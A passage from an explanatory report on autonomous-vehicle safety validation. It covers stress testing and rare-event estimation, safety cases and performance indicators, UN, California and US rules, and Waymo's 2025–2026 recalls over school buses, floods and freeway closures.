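$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of that run's events in normal traffic, and *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is their probability in the altered simulation.

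Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the van on one pass in 1,000. Independently, the detector misses her for the first half second one time in 1,000. The car hits her only if both happen, so the crash probability is one in a million. The developer raises both probabilities to one in ten, so about one run in 100 ends in a crash, and then gives each crash a weight of (0.001 / 0.1)², or 0.0001. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The error is still about 10%, but the developer has used 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

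The estimate is correct on average only if every kind of crash that can happen in normal traffic can also happen in the altered simulation. If the car would crash on wet leaves but the developer never simulates them, the estimate will be too low, and the error calculated from the runs will still look small.

A badly chosen *q* can also ruin the estimate. If the altered simulation makes some kind of crash rarer than it is in normal traffic, each crash of that kind gets a weight above 1, and a single run can dominate the result. This becomes more likely on long trips, because the weight is the product of thousands of ratios, one for each moment.

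Subset simulation, another method, divides a rare event into steps. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as replacing one difficult estimate with a series of easier ones. The car might come within five metres of a pedestrian in one run in 100. In one in 100 of those runs it might come within one metre, and in one in 100 of these closer runs it might hit her. Estimating the probability of each step with a 10% error takes about 10,000 runs, so the developer could estimate the one-in-a-million probability of a collision with about 30,000 runs. The combined error would be at least 17%.

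### Searching for the most likely failure

An engineer who wants to repair the software may care less about the crash rate than about which failure to fix first. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

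where the *a*'s are disturbances, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden step, the *s*'s are the resulting states of the simulation, and *E* is the set of failures.

Suppose the detector has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in each image, and the car hits her if the detector misses her in five images in a row. The probability of this failure is 0.001%. The car also hits her if the detector misses her in two images and a lidar scan arrives late, as one in 500 does. The probability of this second failure is 0.002%, so AST should return it because it is twice as likely as the first. A search that ignored probabilities might return an impossible failure, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the road at 40 mph.

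A second program learns by trial and error which disturbances to add. Its reward at each moment is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole sequence. If the run ends without a collision, the program receives a penalty that increases with the closest distance between the vehicles. The program doesn't need access to the planner's code.

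Researchers first applied AST to aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Warner and colleagues say they were the first to try it on a commercial planner. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, in the same kind of cut-in where random errors had caused none in 2,000. This percentage measures how well AST had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck crashes in cut-ins.

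They also found AST's best-known weakness, that it keeps finding the same kind of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, along with AST's tendency to find crashes no driver could avoid. They improved the search by building knowledge of driving into the reward. Beard and Baheri (2022) instead had the search track how much it had already explored, in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*.

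Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling. This method starts with random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on them and repeats the process. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents of computing each, compared with two cents for AST. However, the collisions were more varied, and the sensor errors that caused them were more plausible. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures, and probably more useful to Torc than hundreds of copies of the same crash.

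The search can also disturb the sensor data. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), simulated bad weather added false lidar points, and the software predicted that a vehicle driving straight ahead would turn across the car's path. A car that brakes for such a prediction could cause a rear-end crash.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) includes a version of its method for finding failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use this to compare last month's software with this month's. It might have caught the school-bus fault, provided the simulation included school buses.

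### Dense learning and its successors

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to estimate crash rates faster. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves around a self-driving car, then used importance sampling to correct the estimated crash rate, since such moves are rarer in real traffic.

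A program can learn almost nothing about how to cause a crash from ordinary traffic. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps. A standard learning method made no progress on the full data but learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%. To keep the importance weights under control, most vehicles continued to drive normally, and only the most critical one sometimes made a dangerous move.

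| Test | Runs in normal traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

(These are the runs needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. They don't include the training, and nobody drove the real car 25 million times; that number is a calculation.)

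To check the correction, the researchers simulated 234 million runs in normal traffic, which produced about 37 crashes, and 3.15 million runs in the trained traffic, which produced about 10,000. After weighting, the crash rates agreed for each type of crash. This is convincing evidence that the method gives the same crash rates as its own model of normal traffic. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" in this sense, not to mean that the rates are right for real roads.

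The real car was a Lincoln running an earlier version of Autoware. It drove on an empty track while a computer added virtual vehicles, so the test included real steering and brakes but no real traffic for the sensors to detect.

*TeraSim* (Liu, 2025) turned this line of work into an open-source traffic simulator. The 2026 assessment used it to estimate that Autoware.Universe crashes once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform that nobody offers as a driverless taxi, so the result isn't evidence about Waymo. It does show that the method can measure a bad system quickly. A system that crashes less often than people is harder to measure, and neither part of the assessment includes one.

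### Generated traffic and generated scenes

If the aim is only to find failures, developers can leave out the correction and reward the simulated traffic for every crash it causes. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, three vehicles surrounded the car and left it no room to escape, which reveals little about the car's software. In another, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lanes into the car. A careful driver might have avoided that crash, so an engineer would want to examine it.

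These simulations usually represent vehicles as boxes with a position and a speed, which tests the planner but not the cameras. To test the whole ADS, developers need images and lidar data, which they can reconstruct from logs. Gaussian splatting, a common method, represents a recorded street as a huge number of small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then draw the street from a slightly different position. But if the simulated car swerves three metres to the left, its view may include the side of a van that no camera recorded, and the image becomes badly distorted.

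A learned world model fills such gaps by generating what the car would probably see. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 had learned from a very large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the result by changing the car's movements, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or typing a description such as "snowy". Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

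Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded. This may be the most useful feature, because it starts from real events, including those where no Waymo was present.

Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement contains demonstrations and no measurements. The lidar data are the biggest uncertainty. Waymo's cars have presumably recorded few elephants, so the model must infer from videos how laser pulses would reflect off one. Errors in the simulated lidar data may cause the simulated car to hit the elephant, or help the car avoid it by making it easier to detect.

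### Whether simulated failures happen on real roads

A small inaccuracy in a simulation can change the result. From 25 mph, a simulated car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 7.8 metres. If the real car brakes at only 7 m/s², it needs 8.9 metres. With a pedestrian 8.1 metres away when the brakes take effect, the simulated car stops in time, but the real one hits her at about 7.6 mph.

Simulated braking is easy to check on a test track. To check generated images, engineers could have the world model recreate a recorded drive and compare what the detector finds in each version. Whether the detector still finds a pedestrian matters more than how many pixels differ. This check works only for scenes recorded with the car's sensors, which excludes the rare scenes for which the world model is most valuable.

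Simulated traffic needs to be checked against statistics from real traffic. The simulated human drivers in the Autoware assessment had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021. The types and locations of the crashes were also similar to those in Ann Arbor. This agreement is impressive, although the simulator was designed partly to match real crash statistics. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation. Even if the simulated human drivers are perfectly realistic, the simulated Autoware car may not behave like a real one.

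In the same assessment, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts in simulation. The researchers reported this to its developers, who found the problem and fixed it. This repair is the assessment's best evidence that a simulated failure was genuine, because it shows that the fault was in the driving software and not just in the simulator. But it concerns only one kind of failure and does not show what share of simulated crashes would happen on a road. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality, and Waymo's announcement gives no example of a failure that the world model predicted and a car later had.

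A proper test of a simulator would recreate a sample of its runs on a track, using dummies and remote-controlled targets. If engineers recreate 50 simulated failures and only 30 recur, then effort spent fixing about 40% of the simulated failures may be wasted. Engineers should also recreate 50 runs that the car passed in simulation, because a real failure that the simulator missed is more dangerous than a false alarm. Even if the car passes all 50 on the track, the true share of failures among such runs could still be up to about 6%.

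*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises researchers who publish failure rates without such evidence. Its example is the CARLA leaderboard, which adds up failures from different kinds of test without explaining how often those situations occur in real traffic. A car could score badly because of events it would almost never meet, or score well despite failing at something common. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a similar call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, estimating the remaining risk and judging how far to trust the simulator.

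### Failures outside the search

A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. Feng and colleagues cite a model that describes driving scenes in six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. Their own study mainly varied the moving objects and the road geometry. Even after a billion simulated miles, it could have missed a car's failure to avoid a construction zone, which is a temporary change, or a flooded road.

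World models make it easier to add the other layers, but an engineer still has to think of a flood and request it. Dashcam videos and reports of other companies' incidents are better sources of unexpected situations, because they don't depend on anyone's imagination. ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep looking for problems after the cars enter service.

Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 hard stops from its logs by cause, and 20 causes appear exactly once. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next hard stop has a new cause is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the fleet makes 4,000 hard stops a day, about 80 would have new causes. The estimate holds only while the cars drive in the same places and conditions, and it doesn't show whether the new causes are dangerous.

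Another way to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered is to compare two independent searches, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 40 kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. But if both teams use a simulator without floods, neither will find the failures that floods cause, and the estimate will not include them.

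## The safety case and outside checks on it

A developer has to decide whether to launch a self-driving car while some failures remain undiscovered, no matter how long it searches for them. No single source of evidence is enough, whether simulation results, track tests or records from test drives. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to industrial disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

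### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis day and night in a district where the speed limit is 25 mph. The part of its safety case that deals with pedestrians might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the service poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in this district | The three claims below |
| **1.** The car detects a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of her becoming visible, in all but one in 10,000 encounters | 100,000 recorded encounters with three late detections |
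| **2.** Once it has detected her, it responds at least as well as an attentive human driver | 5,000 simulated conflicts, 100 of them repeated on a test track |
| **3.** If it can't continue, it stops safely and someone moves it promptly | 300 deliberately planted faults, and a drill in which half the fleet needs help at once |

Three late detections in 100,000 support the first claim well, because they put the true rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But this holds only if the pedestrians the cars meet after launch resemble those in the recordings. The company recorded between April and August, so it is assuming that pedestrians are as easy to detect in November.

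The argument also has a gap, because all three claims could be true while the top claim is false. Nothing in the table covers how fast the car should approach a place where a pedestrian may be hidden, which was the main dispute after the Santa Monica crash.

### What happens when a threshold is crossed

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use such indicators.

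The car can't measure the share of pedestrians it misses, which would be the obvious indicator for the first claim, because it can't count people it hasn't detected. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests indirect measures, such as how uncertain the perception software is. The company could also work backwards through its recordings at the depot. Once a pedestrian is in full view, a program can trace her back to the first image in which any part of her was visible and compare that time with when the car detected her.

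Suppose the fleet passes 200,000 pedestrians a week, and the company sets the threshold at 20 late detections. For the first few months there are about eight a week, but in a wet week in November there are 26. If the average were still eight, chance would produce more than 20 in only about one week in 10,000, so the cars' detection has almost certainly got worse. Engineers look at the 26 recordings and find that most of the pedestrians were wearing dark coats or carrying umbrellas, which were rare in the summer recordings.

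Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses ranging from driving more slowly to grounding the fleet. With a 0.3-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², lowering the top speed from 25 to 20 mph cuts the stopping distance from 13.8 to 9.3 metres. A car at 20 mph could therefore detect a pedestrian about half a second later and still stop in time. The lower speed gives the engineers time to retrain the detector, test it on winter recordings and revise the safety case.

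The advantage of a leading indicator is that it gives a warning before harm occurs, and at this point nobody has been hit. A lagging indicator, such as the number of injured pedestrians, would take much longer to reveal a problem. Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one such crash about every nine months, on average. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

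A claim can also be false without any indicator crossing its threshold. If the depot program, like the car, has trouble detecting pedestrians in dark coats, it will leave them out of the count. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further indicator that counts cases where harm occurred without a warning from any earlier indicator. It would reveal the gap only after somebody had been hurt, and they have not yet tested it on a fleet.

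### From the argument to a launch

Waymo described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Three classes of hazard come under that claim: those built into the vehicle, such as a sensor's blind spot; those that come from how it drives, such as passing too close to people; and those that come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

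Each test method has an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that the result must meet. Waymo's staff must argue that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. In collision-avoidance testing, for example, the ADS must perform at least as well as the NIEON driver model.

Favarò and colleagues also identify what each method leaves out. Collision-avoidance testing covers only conflicts that someone else starts, and only when the car has no faults. Evidence about how fast the car passes a school queue would therefore have to come from another method.

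Before a launch, Waymo compares the results with its targets, and missing a target delays approval. Experts then weigh the evidence as a whole, including whether staff are ready to monitor the cars and deal with incidents. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the decision is partly a judgement. They published the method without the safety case itself, so readers can see which questions Waymo has to answer but not how well it has answered them.

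### Three standards for "safe enough"

The top claim in the small safety case uses the phrase "no unreasonable risk". The standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable by society's moral standards in a given context. Another possible criterion is that the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers, which the industry calls a positive risk balance. A third is that no group of road users becomes worse off.

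Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Fleet A below puts numbers on this. Fleet B is slightly safer than human drivers for everybody, but its developer has programmed it to roll through stop signs when a junction looks empty. All the deaths are over the same distance:

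| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in vehicles | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| Less harm overall? | | Yes | Yes |
| No group worse off? | | No | Yes |

Fleet A saves 50 lives but fails the test for groups. Fleet B passes both numerical tests but would probably fail the test of unreasonable risk, because its developer has automated a traffic violation. Koopman and Widen use rolling stops as an example of behaviour that people would reject even if a study found that it reduced crashes.

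One proposal is to treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together, including limits on total risk and on patterns of harm. This would prevent a developer from offsetting pedestrian deaths against passenger lives saved. It could also delay a fleet that would save lives, although the developer of Fleet A could avoid much of that delay by starting on roads with few pedestrians.

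The constraint for groups also depends on who chooses the groups. If a regulator compares 20 groups and the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers for each, tests at the usual 5% level will wrongly flag at least one group 64% of the time. If the regulator compares only two groups, it could miss harm concentrated in one neighbourhood or among firefighters. Waymo's published figures show fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than the human benchmark. On that evidence Waymo passes for those three groups, but the figures don't cover delayed ambulances.

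Koopman and Widen note that Waymo's public messages mainly compare its cars with human drivers, whereas its safety case is meant to show the absence of unreasonable risk. A good crash record supports that claim but doesn't prove it, as Waymo's school-bus violations show.

### What authorities require

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted both its regulation and its global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which a company finds and fixes safety problems. They must also produce a safety case, test the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on its performance after launch. The system must drive to the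 standard of a competent and careful human.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense because traffic varies too much for a fixed list of tests to cover, and a developer could prepare its cars for those tests. But the outcome then depends on how well an approval authority can question a manufacturer's argument. The accompanying guidance also covers confirmatory testing, so authorities need not rely on documents alone.

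GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers among the vehicles that Regulation 185 covers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the United Nations has given countries until the end of January 2027 to object to the regulation.

Under California's new rules, which already apply, a company that wants a permit has to give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case, including how the evidence supports it. The DMV decided not to require all the evidence, which can be long and highly technical. It recognises several valid approaches, so it didn't prescribe a single standard. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because companies have to keep revising the document.

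A description is easier to review than thousands of test files, but the one in the small safety case might mention "100,000 recorded encounters" and leave out the months when the company recorded them. The DMV can request specific information about incidents on public roads, but by then the assumption may already have failed. It can also restrict a fleet without taking it off the road entirely. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways but not from other streets.

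In the US, by contrast, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall. These standards mainly cover conventional equipment such as brakes and mirrors. They don't test how well an ADS drives, and a manufacturer can certify a robotaxi without presenting a safety case.

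Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, met all the federal standards, and began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 of the vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and some of the standards assume that a car has them.

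NHTSA is examining the data and procedures behind the certification, and in particular whether Tesla decided that some requirements don't apply to an automated vehicle. Tesla would have a case, since a rule about where a driver's foot goes has little purpose in a car without a driver. But certification would mean much less if manufacturers could decide for themselves which rules were obsolete. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the government both want to remove these barriers and may disagree mainly about how fast.

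Opening the audit doesn't mean NHTSA has found a violation. A favourable result also wouldn't show that the Cybercab drives safely, because the audit concerns its certification, not how it responds to pedestrians.

| Rules | Main check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority assesses the safety case and management system before approving a vehicle type | Adopted, not in force |
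| UN global technical regulation | Similar requirements, which each country has to put into its own law | Adopted, not binding on manufacturers by itself |
| California's 2026 rules | The DMV reviews a description of the safety case and can restrict a fleet | In force |
| US federal standards | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and NHTSA can investigate and require a recall | In force, with several standards under revision |

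(China is preparing national rules based on the global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.)

### What outside auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed the company's policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices and spent several days on site. TÜV SÜD confirmed that both programmes followed best practices from AVSC, an industry consortium, and that the safety case programme also met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases.

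Waymo's announcement describes an audit of how the company produces and manages its safety case, which is different from checking whether the claims are true. The announcement mentions no test of how the cars drive. In the small safety case, such an auditor might confirm that somebody had written down the assumption about pedestrians and reviewed it on schedule. The auditor would need recordings or a test track to find out that the cars are late to detect pedestrians in dark coats.

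The following month, the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance. This showed that a programme can follow best practice and still be unable to handle hundreds of cars that need help at once. The auditors' finding could still be correct, because they had compared the programme with a document on best practice. It would be useful to add a drill in which the auditor, not the company, chooses the day and the number of cars.

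An earlier TÜV SÜD review went further in this respect. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that the review covered Waymo's programme for working with police and firefighters, and included closed-course tests of whether the car recognised officers' instructions and could handle an active accident scene. In Waymo's announcement (2024), its head of safety best practices said the company had spent years informing industry best practices. Its expertise may well have improved those practices, but a company that helps write a standard is also more likely to meet it.

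### Whether developers can judge their own case

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to launch, so its staff may look for evidence that the car is safe and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. According to Hawkins, her other main objections are that companies often write the case after finishing the design, too late to influence it, and that they treat the case as paperwork.

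The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the review as evidence that safety cases can create a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins draws a different lesson, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. Both readings are fair, but one accident can't show how often bad safety cases give false reassurance.

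Leveson also said that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this claim bold. Higher rates are weak evidence that safety cases cause accidents, since governments are more likely to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says research has shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

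Hawkins's remedy is for the developer to stop after adding each level of the argument and look for evidence that a claim is false or that its supporting evidence is inadequate. For the first claim in the small safety case, a recording of a missed pedestrian in a dark coat would be evidence that the claim is false. The absence of winter recordings would be evidence that the support is inadequate, and a reviewer could have noticed that gap before launch by checking the recordings' dates. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump, so his example doesn't show how well it would work for a robotaxi.

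Waymo's template has a column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments. Favarò and colleagues added them because they recognised their format could encourage confirmation bias. However, they describe the counter-arguments column as a place to record alternatives and why the company rejected them. An employee could fill it in carefully without looking for evidence against the argument, such as a pedestrian the car had missed.

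Performance indicators are a better protection because the company can't choose which pedestrians its cars meet after launch. It can still change the threshold, though. A manager who sees 26 late detections in a week might decide that the limit should have been 30, perhaps for a good technical reason. If the regulator received the original threshold before launch, the company would have to justify the change to the regulator.

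## Failures in deployed robotaxis and whether the fixes held

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. In all three cases, Waymo changed the software or restricted where the cars could go, but the same kind of failure happened again. Waymo also filed recalls, which are formal notices to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect and that the manufacturer will repair it. For a robotaxi, the repair is usually a software update, so a recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road.

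### School buses

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around its front, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its bus cameras. It had found 20 violations by the start of December. None of its drivers had reported one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

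Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found the fault in the August release, which made some cars drive on because they might be obstructing the bus. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

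On 20 November the district complained of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it about an update, according to Reuters' *US Probes Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, since installing it took 12 days. But on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received it, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students were boarding, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

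The citations suggest more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 of them to the August release, but CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that it had received 20 in Austin alone by 1 December. At least eight therefore had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not established. In some cases the signals may have been hidden from the car, as in Waymo's account of Atlanta. A different fault, the remote worker's wrong answer, led to the same result in Austin on 12 January 2026.

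The district asked Waymo to stop driving for four hours each morning and four each evening, when its buses are busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. It told FOX Business that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since people pass stopped buses too, but doing better than human drivers is a lower standard than always obeying the law.

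In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported. This is encouraging, but it suggests citations continued for about four months after the remedy. The query is also meant to find the causes of those later violations, which are still unknown.

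### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

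Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This was a sensible first step because Waymo could take it the same day, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. The remedy did not change how the vehicles respond to water, so a car that met a flood anyway would presumably have behaved as before. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report.

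In May, two Waymo robotaxis stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. It had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

It is unclear whether the Atlanta cars were on the kind of fast road that the restrictions covered. If they were, the weather controls missed a flood; otherwise, the controls may have worked as designed but been too narrow. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a final remedy since, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars now stop before deep water or are only kept away from it more effectively.

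### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, Waymo's software engineering director, had already pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company therefore knew about both kinds of hazard before they caused trouble.

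The first incidents happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up in the construction zone and that police chased it. Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

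According to the recall report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. For instance, a car might move between two cones to get away from a vehicle that seems too close. The update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo added better advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistance more ways to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

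The update seemed to work for about three months. But according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a later recall report lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had expanded its service area in California in August, so its cars may have been encountering more closures. If so, those three months were weaker evidence that the update worked than they appeared.

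Two of the November incidents led to Waymo's ban from California freeways. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how, the next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, so Waymo may not have tried to fix the behaviour seen in the second incident.

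California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and citing the danger to construction workers. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after corrective actions for the ones in May. Waymo responded that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

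The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work. On 19 November the company filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the fix the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo filed a separate recall that day over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished installing the update for this recall on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

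### Sorting the causes

These failures look alike from the pavement, because in each one a car goes where it should have stopped. They need different repairs:

| What went wrong | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car did not recognise the scene | Ramp closures in Phoenix | Waymo's recall report |
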